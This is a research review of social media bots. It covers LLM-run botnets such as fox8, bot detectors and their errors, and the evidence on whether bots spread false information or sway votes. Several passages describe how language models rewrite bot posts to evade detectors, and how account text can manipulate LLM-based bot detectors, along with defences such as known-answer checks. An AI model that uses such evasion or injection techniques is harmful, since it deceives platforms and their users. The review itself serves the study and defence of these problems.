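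Individually, the accounts looked ordinary. They averaged 74 followers and 150 tweets, and most were more than seven years old, which a detector that relies on account age would have counted as a sign of a human user. Many posted selfies that the operator had copied from other sites. Botometer gave nearly all of them human-like scores, so its recall was close to zero. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, gave their tweets scores near zero, even the ones that contained ChatGPT's refusals.

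OpenAI's classifier looked more promising. Yang and Menczer bypassed its length limit, averaged its scores over each account's tweets, and compared the 1,140 bots with 1,140 human accounts from older datasets. The best threshold, 52.7 out of 100, gave an F1 of 0.84. These 2,280 accounts make up the fox8-23 dataset, which Qiao, Tang and colleagues call Fox-2023.

The detector has a high false positive rate despite that F1. The bots' scores averaged 57.7 with a standard deviation of 2.6, and the humans' averaged 48.6 with a standard deviation of 9.7. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the threshold catches about 97% of the bots but also flags about a third of the humans. When the researchers applied the threshold to 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, it flagged 815, or 41%. They inspected the 250 with the highest scores, found only a few that looked suspicious and could not confirm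 that any of those used AI. Many of the false positives had only one or two very short tweets.

The accounts' relationships were more revealing. Each followed about 13 others in the botnet, with little variation, whereas follower counts vary enormously among real users. Two accounts in the botnet were also about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts from the rest of the 9,112. The researchers had used the accounts' shared links to select them, but not their following or reply patterns, so those patterns are better evidence that one operator ran the accounts. Yang and Menczer suggest that a coordination detector could use such signals, but they didn't test whether one would have found the botnet without the refusals.

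The search could only catch careless operators. Yang and Menczer expected others to filter out refusals, which is easy to do, or to use models that don't refuse.

### Cases from governments and companies

In July 2024, American authorities announced they had searched 968 X accounts and seized two internet domains belonging to a Russian bot farm. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024), the state broadcaster RT developed the system and Russia's Federal Security Service operated it. The operators used AI to create fictitious people, many supposedly American, and promoted the Russian government's messages through them. X suspended the accounts that were still active. The authorities had warrants and help from Canadian and Dutch agencies, which gave them far better evidence than an outside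 researcher can get from an account's public posts.

AI companies can sometimes spot a covert operation from the requests its operators send to their models. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it had shut down covert operations tied to China and other countries. *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?* (Ng and Carley, 2025), citing press coverage of the announcement, reports that the operations used OpenAI's models to produce social media material about particular countries and topics, and that AI had not gained them much engagement. In its threat report for the first half of 2026, Meta described a domestic influence operation in Pakistan that made wide use of AI.

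These cases show that operators use language models and AI-generated personas. They are weak evidence of how common the practice is, because companies report only the operations they have caught and chosen to describe. AI companies also cannot inspect the requests of operators who run open models on their own computers.

### Are AI swarms already running campaigns?

In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, concluded that there was "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous AI swarms conducting influence operations at scale. By a swarm they mean a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities or roles, share information, adapt to what happens and pursue a common goal with some independence. They place AI-enabled operations on four levels:

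1. People use a model to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. People direct many accounts, each with its own invented identity.
3. AI agents adjust their messages and targets to the response they get, with less supervision.
4. AI agents also revise their intermediate goals and divide up the work among themselves.

The Russian bot farm seems to fit the second level. The fox8 accounts had invented identities too, but Yang and Menczer suspect that the accounts followed preset rules for when to post, reply or repost, and used ChatGPT only to write the text. The experiment in which bots learned to avoid suspension came closer to the third level, but it took place on a closed research platform.

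A lack of clear evidence is weak grounds for concluding that nobody is running a swarm. *IO Factory* (2026) points out that researchers have limited access to platforms and only fragmented data, and that important signals may become clear only after a campaign has unfolded. A well-run swarm would also be harder to document than a botnet that posts its language model's refusal messages.

Schroeder and colleagues give a reason to expect partly human operations to come first. People can supply local knowledge, political judgement and accounts that others already trust, while the software supplies volume and translation. In one state-backed campaign they cite, the operators produced more articles when they adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

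Schroeder and colleagues note that language models perform worse in many African languages than in English, which should make fully automated campaigns in those languages less convincing. But the shortage of data that limits the models also weakens automated moderation and coordination detectors, so speakers of these languages are not necessarily safer.

### Rewriting old bots to look human

Since researchers have few labelled examples of real language-model bots, most tests use altered or simulated accounts. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT to detect bots, with good results, and also tested how far language models could help bots escape detection. They had models rewrite the posts of bots in TwiBot-20 and choose which accounts the bots should follow or unfollow. They kept the bots' account ages and follower counts the same, since a language model can't easily change those.

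BotRGCN, a graph neural network, had the largest drop, with its F1 falling by 30% in the worst case, from 0.766 to 0.539. The accuracy of BotPercent, which combines several kinds of classifier, fell from 0.755 to 0.649. Feng and colleagues' own detector was harder to fool, and its accuracy fell from 0.899 to no lower than 0.850. However, an operator who knew about it could presumably target the clues it uses.

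This 2024 study used old bot accounts with new text, so its results are mainly useful as an early warning that text and connections are both easy to alter.

### Simulated bots on Reddit

*Bot Sim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced BotSim-24, a dataset built with language-model bots from the start. The researchers collected 1,907 human accounts from six Reddit communities about news, then simulated 1,000 bots among them. Each bot ran on GPT-4o-mini and had an invented person's profile. It had to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict or American politics, and hide this by discussing other news. The researchers also matched the bots' activity to statistics from real users.

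They trained and tested 11 detectors on BotSim-24 and did the same on older datasets. The table gives the accuracy of four of them.

| Detector | Information used | TwiBot-20 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Profile data | 85.0% | 75.7% |
| Recurrent neural network | Posts | 71.3% | 50.8% |
| RoBERTa with a neural network | Posts and profile data | 85.1% | 67.6% |
| BotRGCN | Posts, profile data and connections | 86.8% | 89.9% |

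A detector that labelled every BotSim-24 account human would be right about 66% of the time, so the two detectors that relied heavily on posts learned almost nothing useful. They had trained on other accounts from the same dataset, so unfamiliar data can't explain the drop. Prompted language models also struggled with the posts. GPT-4 was right 39% of the time without examples and 71% of the time with five examples.

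BotRGCN's success is partly an artefact of the simulation. The human posts came from Reddit's past, so the bots could reply to people but no person could reply to a bot. A graph-based detector can learn that an account with replies from real people must be human, which would not work on a real platform. Qiao and colleagues recognised this and reversed some of the links, so that people appeared to interact with bots. As they reversed more links, the accuracy of the best graph-based detectors first fell and then rose. The researchers expect people to interact more with bots as the bots become more convincing, which would reduce the detectors' advantage.

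BotSim-24 gives good evidence that convincing text and realistic activity defeat older text and profile detectors, but much weaker evidence that detectors will find the bots by their connections.

### How simulated bots differ from real ones

Ng and Carley asked instead whether simulated bots resemble the accounts on X. They invented a dispute over a song contest, wrote 169 characters by hand and had GPT-4.1-mini create more. They compared the resulting 45,745 simulated accounts and 77,037 tweets with data on about 200 million real X users. Nobody could label that many users by hand, so the "real bots" must be largely accounts that an existing detector would flag.

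| Average per post | Real bots | People | Simulated bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person words | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.38 |
| Hashtags | 0.54 | 0.49 | 1.93 |
| Words with negative sentiment | 1.56 | 1.59 | 0.01 |
| Words with positive sentiment | 2.88 | 3.10 | 0.003 |

The simulated bots talked about themselves, used many hashtags and showed almost no emotion. They also hardly ever swore, which Ng and Carley attribute to the model's safety training. On these measures, real bots and people are much closer to each other than either is to the simulated bots. A detector that had learned the small differences between real bots and people would have no sound basis for classifying the simulated ones. Tiny-BotBuster, an existing detector, gave the simulated bots an average score of 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.43, so it rated some as clearly human and others as clearly bots.

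A detector trained on these simulated accounts could easily pick them out, but the differences it relies on might not last. When Ng and Carley gave the model more detailed instructions, its rate of abusive words rose to about the human level, but its rate of positive words rose only from 0.003 to 0.53, still less than a fifth of the human figure. At least for this model, the instructions removed only some of the differences.

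A lack of emotion is not a general sign of AI writing. In the 2026 cross-dataset tests, the fox8 bots were the most emotional and aggressive. A bot's style depends heavily on its model and its operator's instructions, so a detector that learns one botnet's style may fail on the next.

### A detector that hardly needs the posts

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed specifically for language-model bots. It uses three kinds of information. The first is the account's profile, including its name, biography and follower numbers. The second is the order in which the account posts, reposts and replies, and how far a compression program can shrink that sequence, since repetitive behaviour compresses well. The third is a summary, for the whole account, of the scores that two existing tools for spotting AI writing give each post.

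TRACE-Bot was the most accurate of the 12 detectors that the researchers compared, scoring 98.5% on fox8-23 and 97.5% on BotSim-24. They then removed information to see what mattered.

| Information used | fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Profile and order of actions | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Order of actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
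| AI-writing scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

The profile alone did as well as the full detector on one dataset and better on the other. Wang and colleagues conclude that profiles give a stable basis for detection and that the other information adds robustness. Another explanation is that the profiles contain shortcuts, like the word "earthquake" in cresci-2017. The fox8 bots' biographies were full of cryptocurrency terms from 2023, while the human accounts came from datasets that researchers had collected years earlier. In BotSim-24, a single language model wrote all the bots' names and descriptions. A detector could score well on either dataset by recognising its particular bots.

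Each test also used accounts from the same dataset as the training, so the results give little evidence of how well the detectors would catch a new botnet. Wang and colleagues also list 1,000 humans and 1,906 bots in BotSim-24, almost exactly the reverse of its makers' figures. If they swapped the labels, the accuracy would be the same, but their figures for catching bots would measure how well the detector recognised people.

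### Training on people and their imitators

Trokhymovych and colleagues avoided several of these problems when they built pairs of real and AI-written messages. They took 73,521 messages by 6,326 users from Reddit and Telegram, in 17 languages. A language model summarised each user's interests and opinions from earlier conversations. Two other models, one small and one large, then wrote replies similar in length to the user's real one, for the same point in the thread. This produced 263,594 pairs.

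The researchers trained three language models to distinguish the real messages from the imitations. The AUC for a single message was about 0.96 or 0.97 on new users from the same channels. They then tested the models on fox8-23, which was not in the training data.

| Detector | AUC for one message | AUC for a whole account |
|---|---|---|
| FastDetectGPT, which needs no training | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| OSM-Det, trained on other AI-written posts | 0.62 | 0.86 |
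| RoBERTa, trained on the pairs | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| mBERT, trained on the pairs | 0.72 | 0.99 |

For a single message, even the best detector did only moderately well, with an AUC of 0.72. Averaging its scores over all of an account's messages made it much more accurate, because errors on individual messages partly cancel out. With 20 messages per account, the AUC was already about 0.97. It would have been about 0.995 if each message were independent and the scores followed bell curves of equal width. The real figure is a little lower, probably because the detector tends to make similar errors on messages from the same account.

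This is stronger evidence than TRACE-Bot's because the detector wasn't trained on this botnet and so couldn't have learned its quirks. But the test covers only one botnet, from early 2023, whose accounts had given themselves away. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors that do well on it "may struggle significantly" against more advanced bots. An AUC of 0.99 also doesn't show which threshold would work on ordinary accounts, and OpenAI's classifier failed at that step.

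### Will the gains last as models improve?

The paired-message experiment suggests that better models will be harder to detect. RoBERTa's AUC fell slightly, from 0.978 on messages from the small model to 0.961 on those from the large one. FastDetectGPT, which was not trained on the pairs, had a larger drop in AUC, from 0.737 to 0.629. Giving the models examples of the user's earlier writing also made their messages harder to detect. RoBERTa did worse on short messages, with an AUC of 0.92 for those under 50 characters, which are common on social media, compared with 0.99 for those over 150.

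Trokhymovych and colleagues conclude that detectors need continual retraining on text from the latest models. That seems feasible, since their method can generate new training pairs whenever a new model appears, without having to catch real bots. But the detector's makers must guess which models bot operators use and how they use them. The researchers deliberately used simple prompts and left out models fine-tuned to imitate a particular person. They consider fine-tuning too expensive for most operators, though more may be able to afford it as costs fall.

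Retraining may also have limits. Yang and Menczer cite theoretical work showing that detection is possible as long as AI and human writing differ at all, but that detectors need more text as the difference shrinks. Under the same assumptions as the 20-message calculation, halving the difference in scores would quadruple the number of messages a detector needs for the same accuracy. Enough messages would be easy to collect from a bot that posts 50 times a day. A large network in which each account posts only twice would be much harder to detect from its text, although its coordination might still reveal it.

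Watermarks could help in principle. A model's developer can build a hidden statistical pattern, such as slightly altered word frequencies, into everything the model writes, and then check posts for it. But according to research that Yang and Menczer review, paraphrasing weakens the signal, and people who run open models can remove the watermark.

Detectors built on language models have another weakness, which is that the text of the accounts they examine can mislead them. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) reports this problem and proposes several defences. One is to warn the model that the account's text may be written to influence it. Another is a known-answer check, in which the detector must also return a response that its operators have fixed in advance. If the response is missing, the account's text may have interfered.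 The complete system, LSABRE, has several models vote on whether the text looks suspicious and applies extra precautions if it does.

Averaged over the two better models tested, accuracy fell from 90% to 73% under the attacks and rose to 86% with the full defence. The researchers chose the components that had done best against these attacks, so accuracy may be lower against new ones. The system wrongly flagged 13% of human accounts as bots. If 5% of accounts were bots, only about a quarter of those it flagged would be bots.

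Accuracy also fell without any attack. When Orenstein and Birman repeated their first test about six months later, one model's accuracy had dropped from 91% to 85% and another's from 89% to 79%. They suspect that updates to the models caused the drop. A platform that relied on such a detector would need to retest it regularly, even if the bots hadn't changed.

### Does AI writing still point to a bot?

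A detector of AI writing can identify bots only to the extent that bots write with AI and people don't. That distinction was already doubtful in 2023, when Yang and Menczer judged that people ran about three-quarters of the accounts that had posted a stock ChatGPT phrase. Many people now use AI to translate, correct or draft their posts. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite research that found a substantial rise in AI-generated text on social media since 2022.

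Suppose 1,000 accounts include 20 language-model bots, and 200 of the 980 people regularly post text written with AI. A perfect detector of AI writing would flag 220 accounts, but only 20 (9%) would be bots. Improving the detector wouldn't help, because its classification of the writing is already correct. The people flagged would include those who use AI to write in a second language.

Detectors could also miss the campaigns that Schroeder and colleagues expect, in which influencers, activists or ordinary citizens choose AI-written messages and post them under their own names. A text detector could correctly recognise the writing as AI-generated, and an account-level bot detector could correctly classify the accounts as human, yet neither would identify the campaign. Investigators would need evidence that someone was supplying the messages centrally, which the accounts' public posts may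 not contain.

Trokhymovych and colleagues say platforms should not use their detector to ban accounts automatically, and that a person should review any penalty. They suggest combining its scores with information about an account's behaviour and connections, though they haven't yet tested how much that would help.

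## Do bots make false information spread further?

Bots have probably increased the number of posts that contain false information, but there is much less evidence that they have greatly increased the number of people who see it. One large study found that accounts flagged as bots posted nearly a third of the tweets linking to low-credibility sources around the 2016 US election. Other studies found that false stories spread further than true ones even without bots, that well-known accounts attract far more reposts than bots do, and that a few very active people can share most of the fake news in a population. The studies mostly address different questions, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. The highest estimates of bots' role also depend on detectors that often mistake people for bots.

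### Who posted links to low-credibility sources

In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) collected every public tweet posted between May 2016 and March 2017 that linked to articles from 120 low-credibility sources, a total of 13.6 million tweets and 389,569 articles. They judged the sites instead of each article because there were too many articles to fact-check. To test this approach, they checked two samples of 50 articles. In each sample, they could verify fewer than 15% of the articles that made factual claims.

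Most articles got little attention and a few spread very widely. The more tweets an article got, the larger the share that came from a small number of accounts. Some accounts had tweeted the same article hundreds or thousands of times, so the researchers suspected automation. They randomly sampled 1,000 accounts that had shared at least one of the articles, and Botometer could score 915 of them. The table divides these accounts at a bot score of 0.5.

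| | Flagged as bots | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 54 (6%) | 861 (94%) | 915 |
| Tweets linking to low-credibility sources | 3,587 (31%) | 8,069 (69%) | 11,656 |
| Tweets per account | 66 | 9 | 13 |

On average, flagged accounts posted about seven times as many of these tweets as unflagged ones. Among the most active sharers, Botometer flagged 33% of the 961 accounts it could score, compared with 6% of the random sample.

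The flagged accounts posted only 4 of the 598 tweets in the sample that linked to fact-checks. But the sample contained only accounts that had shared a low-credibility article, so it can't show what bots in general prefer to share.

### Did the bots cause the spread?

Bots can post many links to a story without making it spread, so Shao and colleagues looked for signs that bots had influenced what people did.

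Researchers examined the first hour after each of the 1,000 most viral articles appeared on Twitter. Likely bots were most common in the first few seconds, and the researchers conjecture that this early activity exposed many users to the articles and helped them go viral. However, software that automatically posts a site's new articles would also be active that early, whether or not it helped them spread. The test also included only articles that went viral, and without a comparison with articles that didn't, we can't tell whether early support from bots made a difference.

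People did most of the reposting, and they reposted accounts flagged as bots about as often as they reposted other people. Shao and colleagues conclude that people could not tell bots from people. But the same pattern would appear if many of the flagged accounts were people.

The researchers also found that when an article had more tweets from likely bots, tweets from likely humans rose more than proportionally. For example, if one article has 10 bot tweets and 20 human tweets, another with 100 bot tweets might have 400 human tweets, which is ten times the bot activity but 20 times the human activity. Shao and colleagues interpret this pattern as amplification, and they did not find it for fact-checks. But in this example, the bots' share of tweets is also lower for the more popular article, at 20% rather than 33%. That could happen simply because interesting stories attract ever more people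 while the supply of bots is limited.

Finally, they removed accounts one at a time from a network of 630,368 accounts that had reposted each other's links before the election, and measured how much activity was left. Removing the most influential accounts, which were unlikely to be bots, reduced activity the most. Removing the accounts with the highest bot scores was the second-best way to reduce the number of different articles in circulation, but it was effective at reducing total reposts only after more than 10% of accounts were gone. The exercise assumes everyone else would have behaved the same way, although some people who reposted an article from a bot would presumably have found it elsewhere.

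### False stories outrun true ones without bots

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, asked whether false stories spread further than true ones and whether bots explain the difference. They took stories that six fact-checking organisations had rated and traced about 126,000 chains of reposts on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people. True stories rarely spread to more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false chains routinely spread to between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. After allowing for differences between the original posters, such as follower numbers, the researchers estimated that people were 70% more likely to repost a false story than a true one.

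"The Spread of True and False News Online" (2018) left out accounts that an early version of Botometer identified as bots from its main analysis. When the bots were put back, true and false stories both spread faster, by roughly the same amount, and the main conclusion that false stories spread farther and faster than true ones didn't change. The results also held with a second detector, with different thresholds, and when every retweet chain started by a bot was removed.

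Bots may still have helped false stories spread. Suppose people repost a true story 100 times and a false one 170 times, and bots add 30% to each. The totals are then 130 and 221. The false story still has 1.7 times as many reposts as the true one, but bots have added 51 reposts to it.

In a journal paper published later in 2018, Shao and colleagues replied that the two studies don't contradict each other. They pointed out that Vosoughi and colleagues covered only fact-checked stories, a small subset of what low-credibility sites publish. They also said the analysis had ignored bots that reshare links first posted by people. That objection is hard to reconcile with the main test, which removed all accounts identified as bots, whatever they had posted. A narrower version is stronger, since removing a bot's reposts does not remove the reposts of people who noticed a story because bots had made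 it look popular. If bots helped false stories more than true ones in this way, the test would miss it.

The test also removed only the bots that the detectors found. An early version of Botometer caught just 21% of the bots in the Rome election campaign, so some bots probably stayed in the data. To produce the whole gap, those bots would have to have heavily favoured false stories. Human behaviour could also plausibly explain the gap, because false stories differed more than true ones from what users had recently seen in their feeds and drew replies that expressed more surprise and disgust. Novelty gives people a reason to repost, though Vosoughi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it causes them to do so.

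### Bots attract less attention than well-known accounts

Bots can post a great deal without attracting much attention. González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, studied tweets about the 2018 Yellow Vests protests in France and the 2017 Catalan independence referendum. About 880,000 accounts took part in the first discussion and 630,000 in the second. The researchers used their own classifier, which labelled about four in ten accounts as bots. They put Twitter-verified accounts that behaved like bots in a separate category, which included news organisations, journalists and public figures and made up less than 1% of all accounts.

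The verified accounts received far more reposts each than the unverified bots, even after the researchers adjusted for follower numbers and activity. Bots reposted others more than chance would predict, but were only slightly more central in the repost network than ordinary users. A bot's tweet got more reposts than a similar tweet from an ordinary user. There were so few verified accounts, however, that they attracted only a small fraction of all reposts, and many ordinary users still had a lot of contact with bots' posts.

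Most estimates of the share of bots on Twitter range from 5% to 20%, so 40% in one discussion would be extraordinary. Many of the flagged accounts were probably people, and González-Bailón and De Domenico warn that their classifier may do worse on unfamiliar data. If it mostly flagged very active people, the small advantage of "bots" over ordinary users might only show that very active people get more attention. The finding about verified accounts is safer, because the researchers used Twitter's badge to separate those accounts from the other bot-like ones. Neither finding is specifically about false information, since the researchers collected all tweets with certain protest hashtags.

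*Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* (Rossetti and Zaman, 2023) gives another reason why bots' high volume may add little reach. The posts that the most bots reposted came mainly from elected officials involved in the impeachment, such as Trump and Nancy Pelosi, who already had very large audiences. Pro-Trump bots reposted Trump 765,512 times. The researchers also estimated each bot's influence from its place in the follower network, its activity and its political position. Bots that supported the QAnon conspiracy theory had less influence per bot than other bots, because their followers tended to agree with them already.

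### How the findings fit together

Some of these studies count posts, some measure how much attention the posts get, and others estimate how much less a story would have spread without bots. Their results can differ greatly for the same story.

Suppose a false story gets 100 posts. Bots write 31 of them, each seen by ten people. Ordinary people write 68, each seen by 100 people, and a politician writes one that 50,000 people see. The bots wrote 31% of the posts but got only 310 of the 57,110 views, or about 0.5%.

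The bots' effect depends on why the politician posted. If the politician would have posted anyway, the story would lose only the 310 views without the bots. If the politician posted only because bots kept mentioning them, the story would lose 50,310 views, or 88% of the total. The post and view counts are the same in both cases, so they can't show how much the bots mattered.

Shao and colleagues found signs that bot operators were trying to get influential users to share false stories. The accounts with the highest bot scores tended to mention users with more followers. One account mentioned Trump in 19 tweets that linked to the same false claim about millions of illegal votes. But the analysis didn't measure how often the mentioned users passed the stories on.

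### The people who share most fake news

Some people also post at a volume that looks automated. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered American voters who were active on Twitter between August and November 2020. In this group, 2,107 people, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the tweets linking to fake news sites. These supersharers were 58 years old on average, and 59% were women.

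The average supersharer posted 16 political links a day, nearly three of them to fake news sites. About 5% of the voters followed at least one supersharer. On average, supersharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news these followers could see from the accounts they followed.

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found little sign that supersharers relied on software to post. Supersharers posted at about the same times of day as other users. About 4% of them used apps that can post automatically, compared with 9% of the people who shared the most political news from other sites. The biggest difference was in reposts, which made up 75% of the average supersharer's tweets and 33% of the average voter's. Reposting takes one click, so someone who spends hours on the platform can post a lot by hand.

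This study can't show what share of all fake news came from bots. The researchers matched Twitter accounts to voter records using names that were unique in a given city or state, which excludes most fake accounts. The study does show that a tiny group of people can dominate the sharing of fake news. Heavy concentration, which Shao and colleagues had treated as one of the first clues that bots were involved, is therefore weak evidence of automation.

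### If some of the flagged accounts were people

Detectors can wrongly flag large numbers of people when bots are rare, and such errors could inflate the 31% that Shao and colleagues found. If Botometer also tended to give very active people high scores, the wrongly flagged people would be the ones who posted the most.

To test for this bias, the researchers compared the Botometer scores of 11,190 accounts with how much each account tweeted. The correlation was −0.007, so busier accounts did not get higher scores on average. The researchers add that many bots post little or delete their tweets, and that Botometer still gives these accounts high scores.

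This is evidence against a simple bias, but it isn't conclusive. The 11,190 accounts were those still available from an original selection of 48,517, and the rest might have looked different. Averaging could also hide high scores for unusually busy people if quiet accounts score high too. The accounts that matter most are also extreme, so a check across ordinary levels of activity may not apply well to someone who posts the same article hundreds of times.

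Baribi-Bartov and colleagues made a more direct check in *Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*. They took a random sample of supersharers whom the fourth version of Botometer had scored at 0.7 or higher. Without knowing which group each account belonged to, they read its tweets for signs of automation, such as bursts of posts, incoherent text or no personal content. If the scores had been reliable probabilities, at least 70% of these accounts would have been automated, but only 7.1% looked as if they might be.

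The next table applies different error rates to the 54 accounts that Shao and colleagues flagged. It assumes that the wrongly flagged people posted as much as the bots.

| Share of flagged accounts that were bots | Bots as a share of accounts | Bots' share of tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 31% |
| 50% | 3% | 15% |
| 7% | 0.4% | 2% |

If half of the flagged accounts belonged to people who wrote half of the flagged tweets, the bots' share would fall from 31% to about 15%. If those people were the busiest half and wrote three-quarters of the flagged tweets, it would fall to about 8%. The last row is probably too pessimistic. The accounts in the supersharer study had already been matched to real voters, so there were few bots for Botometer to find, whereas Shao and colleagues sampled from everyone who had shared the links. They also used an earlier version of Botometer.

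Missed bots would instead make the estimate too low. If 5% of the 861 unflagged accounts were bots that posted at the average rate for that group, they would add about 3.5 percentage points to the bots' share of tweets. If a few of them were very active, they would add more. The estimate is also imprecise because the sample is small and a handful of the 54 accounts could have written a large part of the 3,587 tweets.

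The finding that bots post far more per account is less sensitive to detection errors than the 31% figure. Even if half of the flagged accounts were actually people, the remaining bots would still have posted about six times as much per account as everyone else, assuming the errors were unrelated to how much an account posted.

Some detectors use high activity to define a bot. Rossetti and Zaman also found that bots posted 31% of the tweets in their data, although they made up less than 1% of the 3.6 million accounts. But their algorithm looks for accounts that repost excessively, which is how they define a bot, and accounts chosen for reposting a lot will inevitably post a lot. Supersharers also repost a great deal by hand, so this method could easily count many of them as bots. The matching 31% figure is therefore not independent confirmation of the earlier one.

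### Bots and COVID-19

Researchers also studied how much bots contributed to false information during the pandemic. *Prevalence of Low-Credibility Information on Twitter During the COVID-19 Outbreak* (Yang, Torres-Lugo and Menczer, 2020) took a 10% sample of public tweets from 9 to 29 March 2020 and kept those that used one of two general hashtags and linked to outside websites. Low-credibility sources accounted for 0.89% of these tweets, close to the 0.98% that linked to the New York Times.

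The team then scored the accounts with BotometerLite. Likely bots posted a higher share of the tweets linking to low-credibility sources than of those linking to reliable sources, but people still posted most of the low-credibility tweets. The difference was smaller when the researchers counted each account once.

| Accounts that shared links to | Share flagged as bots |
|---|---|
| Low-credibility sources | 12.1% |
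| The New York Times | 6.5% |
| The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 10.6% |
| Any outside source in the sample | 11.7% |

Accounts that shared low-credibility links were therefore hardly more likely to be flagged than accounts that shared links in general. The New York Times was an exception, with a low share of flagged accounts. Much of the bots' extra volume must have come from a few accounts that posted many times, and very active people can cause the same pattern. The researchers also linked 180 accounts that shared very similar sets of low-credibility sites. Most did not have high bot scores, though several posted suspiciously large amounts of partisan material.

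Estimates for other health topics vary so much that no single figure is very informative. Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026), in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, cite earlier studies that put the share of bots between 0.86% and 45%. Some of that range must reflect real differences between topics, but differences in detectors and thresholds can easily produce a similar spread. The hand checks of pandemic discussions found almost no automation among the accounts that Botometer had flagged, which suggests that the high estimates deserve particular suspicion.

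### Could a few bots tip a story into going viral?

Even if bots write few posts, they might affect how far false information spreads by acting at the right moment. A simple model of reposting shows when this could happen.

Suppose each post or repost by a person leads to an average of 0.8 further reposts by people. One post leads to 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = 4 reposts in total. Now 20 bots repost it. Hardly any real people follow them, so together they lead directly to one more human repost. That repost leads to four others, so the bots have added five human reposts.

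The bots could do much more by making the story look popular. Suppose their activity influences people or a ranking algorithm, and the average number of new reposts prompted by each share rises from 0.8 to 0.95. The original post then leads to 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 reposts instead of four. If the average passes 1, the story can keep spreading until it runs out of new people to reach. For a dull story with an average of 0.3, the same increase would raise the total only from about 0.4 reposts to 0.8.

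Bots could therefore have a large effect on stories that are already close to going viral and almost none on the rest. An average across many stories would hide this difference. The observational studies don't show how much bots raise the average, the number that matters most in this model.

In a more realistic simulation, Li rebuilt the 2023 version of X's ranking system and ran it on posts about the 2024 US election. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of engagement with low-credibility posts and 46% of engagement with high-credibility posts. Changing the weights of likes, reposts and replies did little to reduce the extra exposure that low-credibility posts got from their instant reactions, and sometimes increased it. A rule that held a post back until its predicted replies and quotes were high enough worked better.

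Li's simulation suggests that a feed can favour low-credibility posts without any manipulation, in which case the ranking would cause some of the spread that researchers attribute to bots. The simulation contains no bots, so it can't show how many an operator would need to exploit the ranking. Truong and colleagues, whose 2024 work Li cites, simulated how vulnerable information quality is to manipulation. According to Li, simulations like theirs compare whole algorithms with simple alternatives and don't test individual parts of a real one.

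A simulation's result also depends on how its designers assume people react to bots. If they assume that people repost whatever looks popular, a few simulated bots will have a large effect. Researchers would have to measure how often people actually do this.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements are scarcer, partly because collecting a complete set of links, as Shao and colleagues did, would now be very expensive. Even the July 2026 paper by Karami and colleagues used data from before Twitter became X. The older results may not apply to X, which now sells verified badges and has changed how it ranks posts.

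Bots that use language models could also be more persuasive than the ones in these studies, which mostly reposted or shared links. The operations that companies have disclosed so far, such as those OpenAI shut down in June 2025, don't show a large gain in reach, but the most successful ones may have gone undetected.

On other platforms, researchers have mostly counted suspicious accounts, as in the 2025 study of TikTok, or looked for coordination among accounts, as Cinus and colleagues did. Neither approach measures how much further false stories spread because of those accounts.

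NATO StratCom COE came closer to an experiment by buying fake engagement, because its researchers then knew which activity was fake. But they measured how much of it was delivered, not whether it attracted real viewers. A platform could measure that by counting fake likes and reposts when ranking some harmless posts, chosen at random, and ignoring them for others. The difference in how many real people saw the two groups would be the bots' effect on reach.

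## Do bots change what people believe or talk about?

Researchers have found little evidence that covert accounts change people's beliefs or votes, but better evidence that covert campaigns can change what people talk about. They know much less about whether these campaigns make a view look more popular than it is or make people distrust online debate. Most of the evidence comes from campaigns in which people ran the accounts or spread the content, so it shows little about what automation adds.

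### Did Russian accounts change American votes?

The two most direct studies of beliefs examine the Twitter accounts of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that paid people to post under invented names. *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns*, by Swed and Giemza, describes hundreds of workers running the agency's bots and fake accounts from St Petersburg, so many of the accounts were sockpuppets rather than bots. The results are still relevant to bots, because someone who thinks an account belongs to a fellow American probably reacts to its posts the same way whether a person or a program runs it.

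Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, followed 1,496 American Twitter users through the 2016 presidential campaign. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them three times between April and late October, then asked after the election whether and how they had voted. The researchers also collected every post made in the eight months before the election by the accounts these users followed, 1.2 billion in all, and matched them against Twitter's lists of state-run accounts. They could tell which posts might have appeared in each user's feed, but not which ones the user saw.

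About 63% of the participants could have seen at least one Russian post, which would mean 32 million Americans. But 1% of participants accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. Based on the published totals, the 15 or so most exposed people averaged more than 30,000 Russian posts in their feeds, or nearly 140 a day, while everyone else averaged less than one a day.

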